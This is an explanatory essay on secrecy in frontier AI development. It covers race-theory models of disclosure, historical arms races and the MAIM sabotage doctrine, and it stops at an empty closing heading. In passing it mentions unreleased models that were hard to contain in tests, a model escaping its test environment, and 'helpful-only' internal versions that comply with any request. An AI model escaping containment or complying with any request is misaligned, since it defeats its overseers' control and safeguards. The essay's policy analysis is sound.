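# Binding international rules against secrecy in advanced AI development

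## What is kept secret in AI development, and from whom

Companies and governments can build highly capable AI systems without telling outsiders what those systems can do. Binding international rules against such secrecy would require developers to report certain facts about their work to regulators, other states or the public, and some versions would let inspectors check the reports. The idea borrows from nuclear safeguards, under which participating states declare their nuclear material and admit international inspectors. It also borrows from the International Health Regulations, which require states to quickly notify the World Health Organization of outbreaks that could spread across borders. For AI, such treaties exist only as drafts, though a few governments already require companies to disclose some information under domestic law.

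AI models are programs that learn their abilities from large amounts of data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the program, called the model weights. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model. Some developers publish their weights, but OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American companies, keep the weights of their best models secret.

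Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). More compute generally produces a more capable model, and large amounts of it require a data centre, a site full of specialised chips with the power and cooling to run them. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) puts the cost of a leading training run at close to $1 billion, which few organisations can afford. Those that do pay it are the frontier developers, companies or state projects that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

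Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, whether or not anyone outside ever gets access. Staff may have the model write code, run experiments or generate training data for its successor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) counts only systems that nobody outside the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also counts publicly sold models that the developer uses for work that shapes its own research or infrastructure. The wider definition looks more useful for rule-making, because a company can run a released model in-house with fewer restrictions than its customers face. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, for example, which comply with any request. A model can also be sold in two forms. According to Anthropic's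 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

### Five kinds of secret

The most basic secret is the existence of a project or data centre. A site that nobody knows about is harder to rob or attack, and a company may reasonably not want competitors to learn of a new training run long before the product appears. Rivals, foreign governments, the public and part of the home government may all be unaware of it. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo notes that the leaders of the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress, partly for fear of losing their funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. He expects a secret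 AI project to follow a similar pattern, with the White House informed and almost everyone else at home excluded.

A developer can also admit that a model exists but withhold what it can do. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the evaluation group METR in January 2025, partly defends this. It compares a dangerous new capability to a newly found software flaw, which a responsible finder does not announce at once, and concedes that keeping a model's abilities quiet gives some protection. Delaney and Acharya suggest that delay can also serve the public, since security firms could use a new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. Kokotajlo predicts a motive that is harder to defend, which is company leaders' fear of a public backlash or a government shutdown. Rivals and the public know least about unreleased capabilities. The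 US government knows somewhat more because its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models before release. That testing was voluntary when Delaney and Acharya wrote, and they described policymakers as "flying blind" about models at earlier stages.

How a company uses its models internally is even less visible. Charnock and colleagues list what an outsider would want to know: which tasks the models do, whether they work without human direction for seconds or for days, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies have a real trade-secret reason to withhold precise answers, which could show a competitor how to organise its own research. Charnock and colleagues also mention a public-relations worry, that admitting to little human oversight would attract regulators, but this doesn't justify secrecy. Developers do volunteer some figures, though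 they choose which ones to publish. OpenAI, for example, reported that by mid-August 2026 its research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human working day (cited in Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*).

Safety test results and incidents are a fourth category, and they can take more than a year to become public, as a case at Anthropic shows. Anthropic runs filters that are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on a large set of conversations with contractors, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts at 133 million. The public learned of this on 14 August 2026, from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Not all of that delay was secrecy, because Anthropic itself had failed to notice the gap earlier, as the security blog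 rud.is points out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A duty to report would reveal only the problems a developer already knows about, unless it also required the developer to look for them.

Developers have sound reasons not to publish everything about safety. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) warns that a public description of a company's defences against its own staff could help a malicious employee evade them, and proposes sending that material to regulators in a confidential annex. Anthropic already does something similar on its own terms. It redacted parts of its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, but gave its technical employees the full text, promised it to some external reviewers, and asked those readers whether the redactions were appropriate.

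The fifth category is the technology, meaning a model's weights and the algorithms, or training methods, that produced them. The case for secrecy is strongest for weights, because a thief who copies them needs neither the chips nor the billion dollars. Developers keep them from rivals, foreign governments and the public, but not always securely. Delaney and Acharya report that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers designed models, and that in July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 models belonging to the company xAI.

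Secret algorithms are less clearly valuable than secret weights. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 essay from the safety organisation Redwood Research, argue that the companies have few important technical secrets. They name some past ones. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which help predict AI progress, before Google's DeepMind published them, and OpenAI was at first secretive about training models to reason in written steps. Both are now public knowledge. Open-weight models, whose weights are published, also follow closed models fairly closely. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. That figure probably understates how far behind the open developers' methods are, since Buck and Anders note that many such models learned partly from the outputs of closed ones. Still,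 secrecy about algorithms seems to give a lead of months rather than many years.

### How far ahead the hidden models are

A developer can withhold a model from release without keeping it secret. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because of its hacking abilities, but published detailed test results for it. A model is more troubling when outsiders don't know what it can do or how it is being used.

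In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models "far more powerful" than anything they have released. Mills relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and staff arguing over whether to reserve future models for internal deployment or stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back. In the replies Mills reported, neither company disputed that the models exist.

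The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But public evidence points the same way. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years. Three months earlier, Anthropic had also described on the record a smaller gap between its internal and released models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company disclosed an internal model that staff used heavily and that it had no plans to release. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", then the company's top released model. Either the gap grew between August and November, or Mills's sources use stronger words than a company report does. Anthropic itself may not be able to measure the gap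 precisely, since it acknowledged in August that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

Kokotajlo guessed in April 2025 that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before it is announced publicly. He gave no method, but the guess can be compared with particular cases. The most recent is from METR (2026), which recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, 47 days before the model's release on 9 November.

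| Model | Interval | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | about 6 months | internal use before release, per Delaney and colleagues |
| o1 (OpenAI, 2024) | 10 months | earliest known existence to release, per Buck and Anders |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) | at least 3 weeks | METR's access before release, per Delaney and colleagues |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | 6 weeks | first internal availability to announcement, per Delaney and colleagues |
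| Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, 2026) | at least 47 days | outside evaluation to release, per METR |
| Model 2 (Anthropic, 2026) | no end date | no plan for release as of August, per Axios |

GPT-4 and o1 fall in or just beyond Kokotajlo's range, and the later models with an end date fall below it. This is weaker evidence of a shrinking gap than it appears, because Kokotajlo measures from when the capability first exists, whereas the later intervals start when staff got access or an outside tester examined the model, so they are minimums. The table also omits every model that its developer has never mentioned, and the longest silences would be among those.

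Buck and Anders more recently estimated a slightly different quantity. They asked how many months into the future a well-connected safety researcher would have to see for that foresight to be worth as much as the private information that comes with a job at a frontier developer. Their median guess was 2.5 months, similar to the median answer of the company staff they consulted. This covers everything an insider learns, including how companies do safety training, so it doesn't measure the capability gap alone. They thought competition had forced companies to release faster, and expected the trend to reverse if one company pulled clearly ahead with the help of its own AI. Mills's report suggests that a reversal may have started within six months.

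The podcaster Patel (2026) observes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that a constant gap between internal use and public release hides more progress as development speeds up. Patel also expects the gap to grow, because a public release takes work on misuse filters, legal review and product design that a company could put into the next model. Waiting can bring a large advantage. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, said that the model Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available, and that it had let the company bring some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux was also promoting the model, so these claims may be somewhat overstated. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the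 question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public release.

### Pledges, binding norms and partial disclosure

What outsiders know depends largely on what developers choose to tell them. METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Voluntary pledges make such openness more predictable, but a company can drop its pledge without breaking any law. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies voluntarily pledged to assess the risks of their frontier models, including before deployment.

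A binding norm is a rule that countries or companies are legally required to follow. A binding norm against secrecy can impose a disclosure duty, which requires a developer to report specified facts regularly, or a notification duty, which requires it to report a specified event within a fixed time. California's SB 53 imposes both on frontier developers, who must provide periodic summaries of the risks from internal use and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. An international norm would instead bind the countries that joined it, and each would have to make its companies and any government projects follow the rule.

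Few proposals would end secrecy altogether. METR wrote in 2025 that developers need not share everything about their models. Charnock and colleagues would give the public summaries and let regulators or trusted third parties see the sensitive detail, under non-disclosure agreements if necessary. Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the latest systems can do and outside scientists to be able to study them, while the weights stay secured. Patel goes further than most and would bar developers from using a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days. The company would still keep the weights and could train the public version to refuse dangerous requests.

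The dispute is therefore mostly about which facts should reach which parties, and some facts cause problems whoever receives them. Charnock and colleagues concede that if a company disclosed that it had shifted a large share of its computing power to internal use, its competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own research.

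## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

People have long feared that a company's competitors will rush if they learn how far it has got. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first powerful AI and concluded that the danger grows as the teams learn more about each other. If they are right, a disclosure duty could help to cause the accidents it was meant to prevent. Under some conditions, later models give the opposite result. Much depends on how valuable a small lead is and whether the rivals can slow down together.

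### The 2013 model

In the model, n teams compete. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely. For example, a team with capability 1.5 that takes every precaution scores 0.5 and loses to a team with capability 1.2 and a safety level of 0.6, which scores 0.6 and has a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

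A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The range of possible skill levels, µ, sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. The largest possible lead in skill is twice what a team could gain by dropping all precautions if µ is 2, and half that gain if µ is 0.5.

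Armstrong and colleagues worked out which safety level each team would choose if every team did what was best for itself. That level depends on what the teams know. In this table, Δ is the gap in capability between the top two teams.

| What each team knows | Safety level chosen (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en, otherwise 0 |
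| Only its own (private information) | c/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1, otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everyone's (public information) | Δ/e for the leading team | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e, otherwise the same plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

Teams that know nothing all choose the same safety level, s. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en).

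When each team knows its own strength but not its rivals', strong and weak teams behave differently. A strong team expects to win, so cutting corners on safety would mostly endanger that win. A weak team rarely wins, so it has little to lose by taking risks. Disasters therefore come from weak teams that win, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too.

When everyone's capability is public, the leader need only worry about the team in second place. To overtake, that team would have to set its safety lower than the leader's by more than the capability gap, Δ. It will try this unless the leader's safety is already down to Δ/e, so the leader lowers its safety to that level. At e = 1 and a gap of 0.25, the leader takes a quarter of full precautions and the chance of disaster is three in four, even if both teams are very capable. Two teams with equal capability take no precautions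 at all.

With two teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Case | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first case, where enmity is at its maximum and skill varies widely, the race is completely safe if teams don't know even their own capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is one third. Publishing everyone's capabilities reduces the risk in the quarter of races where the gap is more than 1, because the leader then takes full precautions, but the added risk in close races outweighs that benefit.

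In the second case, where enmity is lower and the range of skill is narrow, public information is safer than private. Under private information, even the strongest possible team takes only a third of full precautions, and the average winner takes about two ninths. Under public information, the leader's safety is twice its lead, and this safety level averages a third. The drop in enmity from 1 to 0.5 explains much of the reversal, because it doubles the leader's safety at a given lead under public information but raises a team's safety by only a third under private information.

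The main conclusion, that more information increases danger, is too strong even for this model, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss low enmity. Total ignorance is still safest in every case. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI researchers were close to total ignorance because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers are no longer in that position because they test their own models constantly, so the relevant comparison for them is between private and public information.

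### When a lead doesn't guarantee victory

Any lead in score, however tiny, wins the 2013 race for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up for a race between two states but added luck. Each state's performance k is still its capability minus its safety, and its chance of winning follows a logistic contest function:

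Pr(state 1 wins) = exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

The parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, sets how much a performance lead affects who wins. At m = 0 each state wins half the time whatever it does, and as m grows without limit the model reverts to that of Armstrong and colleagues. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20.

Disclosure now has two opposing effects. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, because the laggard sees little point in taking risks to catch up and the leader no longer fears that it will. States that discover they are close cut their precautions to get ahead. How far they cut them depends on decisiveness (m). In the equations, with enmity at 0.9, two exactly level states take full precautions up to about m = 2.2, but only 37% of that level at m = 6 and 11% at m = 20.

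The danger under private information is that a state may wrongly believe it is losing. In 1947 Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one. This danger also falls as luck becomes more important, but more slowly, because weak states that can't see their rivals keep taking risks. In the simulation with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, private information is therefore more dangerous up to about m = 6, and public information is more dangerous above that. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's plain-language summary is that there is "no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive".

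Nobody has measured m for a real technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how confident developers are about what further effort will achieve, and they apply this to the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the US could forecast the remaining work fairly accurately. It later went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The case fits the model only loosely, because the US had also gone to war with Germany by then, which raised enmity, and the bomb's designers had done calculations that made Teller's scenario look improbable.

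Emery-Xu and colleagues also modeled a race in which the loser can cause accidents, which seems closer to AI, where several developers run frontier models at once. Risk rose under all three information conditions because each state then benefits less from its own precautions.

### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues' model predicts high risk when a state privately fears that it is far behind or publicly learns that it is close, and low risk otherwise. They offer one historical case for each combination of gap (large or small) and information (private or public).

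| | Small gap with the leader | Large gap with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's bomb (low risk) | Intercontinental missiles (high risk) |
| Public information | The space race (high risk) | The Non-Proliferation Treaty (low risk) |

In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles by 1959, and the US began a rapid build-up. In 1961 the US learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This missile gap is good evidence that a state will hurry if it wrongly thinks it is behind, but poor evidence that the truth calms a race, since the US went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Much of this was also a contest over numbers of an existing weapon,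 which is not the kind of race the model describes. The case supports verified disclosure more than disclosure as such, because Khrushchev had made a false claim that nobody could check rather than simply keeping quiet.

Sputnik is the clearest of the four cases of disclosure speeding up a rival. President Eisenhower gave the speed of the American satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, also in October 1957. He then made it urgent, and the US launched its own satellite within four months, after a failed attempt in December. From 1964 to 1966 the US spent more than 4% of its federal budget on its space agency, NASA. The evidence that it also cut corners on safety is much weaker. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the Challenger disaster, but that happened in 1986, long after the race to the Moon was over. Sputnik is also hard to separate from the missile case,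 although the two are in opposite corners of the table, because they involve the same countries in the same month and the rocket that carried Sputnik was an intercontinental missile.

South Africa ran a secret nuclear weapons programme from 1971, assembled its first bomb in 1979 and had six by 1990. No rival started a race in response, which Emery-Xu and colleagues credit to secrecy. This is the worst fit of the four cases. The rivals they name, the United States and the Soviet Union, already had enormous arsenals and no reason to race South Africa. The gap between them and South Africa was also large. Secrecy did give South Africa some protection against isolation and retaliation, but not full protection, since the US suspected the programme and stopped exporting nuclear fuel to the country.

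Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states that could build nuclear weapons, including Argentina and Brazil, have chosen not to. In the model, a laggard that can see how far behind it is won't bother to race, which would explain this restraint. But the treaty also gives its members access to civilian nuclear technology, and a state that broke out of it would risk strong international retaliation. The model includes neither incentive. So although openness and restraint can coexist, we can't conclude from this case that openness alone produces restraint.

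### Rivals that speed up

Both models fix each side's capability at the start, so news about a rival can change how careful a developer is, but not how many chips it buys or how soon it begins its next training run. Neither model allows a frightened rival to attack the leader's project or the two sides to make an agreement.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) drops the first of these assumptions. In its model, a laboratory finds proof that a capability is dangerous and decides whether to warn the public. A warning helps defenders, such as companies that can repair vulnerable software, but it is also a sign that the laboratory has pulled ahead. A rival then decides whether to start its next research effort sooner. The most advanced laboratories lose the most if rivals chase them, so they keep quiet more often than others.

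Ding's numerical example begins with an accident risk of 3.6%. With a moderate reward for reporting, the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, and the warnings still make everyone very slightly safer. With a larger reward, more laboratories report, but the rival speeds up every time and the overall risk rises. If a confidential channel to defenders is added at the moderate reward, the rival speeds up after 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in risk is more than six times as large.

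A rival discounts a voluntary warning because it knows that the most advanced laboratories tend to stay silent. If the law forced every laboratory to publish, the rival in the example would stop discounting warnings and would always speed up. Ding doesn't calculate the effect of such a law, but the same figures imply that it would raise the accident risk from 3.6% to 3.8%. A duty to report confidentially would lower the risk to 3.2%, even if fewer defenders could act on the reports. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that a faster rival adds more risk than defenders can remove. If defenders could remove more, publication would always help. Still, the example makes a good case for sending some disclosures only to a regulator and the affected defenders.

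There is little real-world evidence that AI developers react this way. According to Ding, OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But that news came from a leak, not a disclosure rule. Ding's other example is weaker. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities in April 2026, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its own cybersecurity tools. But the programme had been running since February, and Ding concedes that it's impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

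*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence that people take more risks after a rival does. In the experiment, 338 participants played in pairs as companies in a race. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5 steps, but each unsafe move raised the chance that the player would win the race and then lose everything. Each participant could see the opponent's last move, progress and accumulated risk. When the two were level and a participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the participant would play unsafe next. The evidence that falling behind had an effect was statistically weaker and depended on which other variables the analysis included. Both results came from exploratory analysis after the pre-registered hypotheses had failed.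 More importantly, the opponent's progress was always visible, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful if it had been hidden.

Disclosure might also help a rival directly, which all of these formal models leave out. A published training method can save a competitor months of work, and even learning that something is possible helps it know where to look. This help might not make the race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, finds that a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a dangerous technology until it catches up, so helping it would add to the risk. In the same model, a very hostile laggard that is already fairly close gambles on unsafe technology to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

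### Rivals that slow down

The argument for openness is strongest when developers would like to slow down but don't trust each other to do so. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study this situation. The later one, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models two firms that choose their speed at every moment and can pause completely. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at its own steady pace. Once the leading firm's capability runs ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

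With full information, the outcome depends on the size of the risk. At low risk, the firms race. At high risk, developing only as fast as safety work allows is stable, and endless racing is not. At intermediate risk, both are stable, so each firm will hold back or race depending on which it expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm's newest models stay hidden from the other for a fixed time. If safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed and models stay hidden for six months, a firm that secretly races can gain the equivalent of three months of top-speed work before its rival notices. At intermediate risk, the firms can sustain mutual restraint only if the hidden period is shorter than a certain limit, because beyond it a firm gains by cheating. They won't hold back together at low risk however much they can see, but they can at high risk despite any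 delay. Racing also remains stable at every level of risk when models are hidden, so openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm which stops can never restart, and that its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is too long, neither firm is willing to stop first, and both may race until disaster. A shorter delay usually helps. But if each firm suspects that the other would never stop, a shorter delay can lead each to keep racing until it sees the other stop. Greater openness can then destroy an agreement to stop together, and only much faster detection makes stopping worthwhile again. In the paper's numerical example, this happens only when each firm gives the other roughly a 7% to 12% chance of being willing to stop at all, so it looks like a problem of very low trust.

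Ding's paper and these two differ mainly in what a rival can usefully do with the news, though their advice seems opposite. Ding's rival can only keep to its schedule or hurry, while the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can reward each other's restraint with their own if they can observe it.

### The race in 2026

Frontier developers can test each other's released models but have to guess about unreleased ones. Because information about progress stays private until release, the models in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* where progress is hidden are probably the closest match. The developers' leaders also talk as if they were in that situation. In January 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so". Anthropic head Dario Amodei agreed but said this would be very hard to enforce. By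 September, Amodei was publicly calling for a slower pace, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had voiced support. Such statements are easy to make, and critics suspect that a slowdown would mainly protect the leading companies. But if the statements are even partly sincere, models of the race that rule out cooperation leave out a real possibility.

AI development also has more than two competitors. In the first worked case of the 2013 model, going from two teams to five raises the risk to 60% with no information and to 67% with either private or public information. With five teams, what they know about each other makes almost no difference to the risk, and the number of teams matters much more.

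Decisiveness is harder to judge. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and much of frontier AI now fits that description, since developers keep improving a known kind of model with more compute. When they advised openness for the early, uncertain stages of a technology, they could still cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, which is no longer safe to assume. But no lead has been decisive so far. In 2026 a lead lasts for months, and rivals keep selling competing models throughout. This would change if one company's AI sped up its research so much that the others could never catch up. Two companies that learned they were level just before that point would have the strongest reasons to cut corners on safety, so publishing detailed capabilities is probably safer now than it would be then.

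The effect on a race also depends on what kind of information is shared. In Ding's model, proof of a hazard makes the rival more reluctant to hurry, and only the hint of progress speeds it up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back only when the risk is high enough, and both are assumed to know how high it is. Real developers don't know this, and they learn less about it when their rivals hide accidents and failed safety tests. Sharing those results could therefore slow a race even where sharing capability scores would speed it up. Safety and capability information are hard to separate completely, though, because a report that an AI model escaped from its test environment also reveals that it was capable of escaping.

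## How a hidden state project can provoke sabotage or attack

A state that thinks it is losing an AI race can try to wreck the leader's project instead of trying to catch up. Political scientists call an attack preventive if the attacker is not under immediate threat but expects to be weaker later. Secrecy could make preventive attacks more likely, because a state that can't see its rival's progress has to guess how close the rival is to success. But hiding a project also gives rivals less reason to fear it and makes it harder to target.

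### Why a state might attack early

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. Suppose two equally strong states dispute something worth 100 points, and each would lose 10 points by going to war. Each can expect 40 points from fighting, so both should prefer to split the 100 evenly. Fearon gave two main reasons why they may fight anyway. One is private information, since each state knows its own strength and resolve best and can gain by bluffing about them. The other is a commitment problem. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise not to exploit its new power, but nothing will force it to keep the promise, so its neighbour may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

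Both problems could arise if state A runs a secret AI project and state B fears that the result will give A overwhelming military power. A's promises would do little to reassure B. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect that American assurances of peaceful use would not comfort Russia, for example. B also doesn't know how close A is to succeeding. It could wait for better intelligence, but if A succeeds first, B may never get another chance to stop it.

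Some invented numbers show how this uncertainty affects B's choice. B starts with 50 points and will end up with none if A's project succeeds. If B destroys the project now, it loses 10 points, mostly from retaliation, and keeps 40. If B puts the chance that A is about to succeed at q, waiting leaves B with an average of 50 × (1 − q) points, so B attacks when q is above 20%. If B would lose only 2 points by attacking, as it might with a deniable cyberattack, it attacks when q is above 4%. If attacking would risk a major war and lose B 40 points, it attacks only when q is above 80%.

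Now suppose that B can see exactly how far A has progressed, and that attacking means a loss of 10 points. B will attack only if A is about to succeed. If B would otherwise have correctly put the chance of that at 50%, it would have attacked, and this knowledge prevents half of those attacks. If B would have correctly put the chance at 10%, it would not have attacked without the knowledge, but now it attacks in one case out of ten. Openness therefore prevents attacks based on false alarms, but it can cause attacks by confirming a fear. It does not solve the commitment problem, which remains even if both states know everything.

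The state leading the AI race may also have a reason to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider wars that a state might start to secure the advantages of advanced AI for itself or to deny them to a rival.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In the example, A may also decide not to build the project if it knows that B will see it and destroy it. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

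The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. But while a nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, a state under MAIM would disable a rival's AI project before it succeeded. It could start with covert operations that spoil a training run and go as far as physically destroying data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar escalation that also includes attacks on the supply of AI chips. It adds that a state may also act because it fears its rival will lose control of the AI.

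The threat can deter only if each state can find the other's AI projects and tell a dangerous one from a data centre that merely serves customers, in time to act. The builder must also believe that its rival can do this. Hendrycks and Khoja name "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy, as one activity that would clearly justify sabotage. Satellite photographs can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are doing research or answering customers' questions.

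A hidden project weakens the threat because the builder may expect to finish before anyone notices. In the numerical example, A gains 50 points if it succeeds and loses 20 if B attacks, so it will go ahead unless it thinks the chance of being caught in time is above 71%. Secrecy also gives a state less reason to abandon its project, because it may be attacked anyway if it can't prove it has stopped. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that rumours alone could frighten a state into acting, and they propose inspections partly for that reason.

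### The critics and the reply

The most detailed criticism of MAIM on this point is Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), published in a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold thinks that chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to a rival's progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American models, partly because of better algorithms. A state could also overestimate a rival's progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, the US might mistake this for a rush towards superintelligence and respond with sabotage.

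Arnold adds that progress may come in sudden spurts, that laboratories spread across many sites are hard to watch, and that watching them is itself provocative. A spy who can tell how close a rival is can probably also steal its methods. If two states each fear that the other believes them close to success and is therefore about to attack, both have a reason to attack first.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a different objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. As Hendrycks and Khoja summarise it, a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. In the example, A would lose only its project if B attacked, so A might as well try, however likely B is to catch it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also doubts that the threat is credible, arguing that neither the US nor China could hit hundreds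 of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, in which case there would be no obvious moment to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They say poor visibility would push frightened states towards rash attacks even without it. They think most forecasts leave months or years between the start of recursion and superintelligence, which gives rivals time to act. Even a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise threshold. No state has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack, although the US has never said exactly what would provoke a nuclear response.

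The first reply is right about where the danger comes from, but it doesn't make the threat of sabotage any more reliable. The comparison with the power grid is weak because everyone can see a blackout, while recursion is hard to see from outside a laboratory. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if the victim can't identify the saboteur, yet they want early sabotage to warn the victim that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack is a poor warning, since the victim may not know who objects or what would satisfy them. They concede that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification, which makes MAIM partly an argument for binding disclosure, with sabotage as the penalty for states that hide their projects.

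### When being seen is the danger

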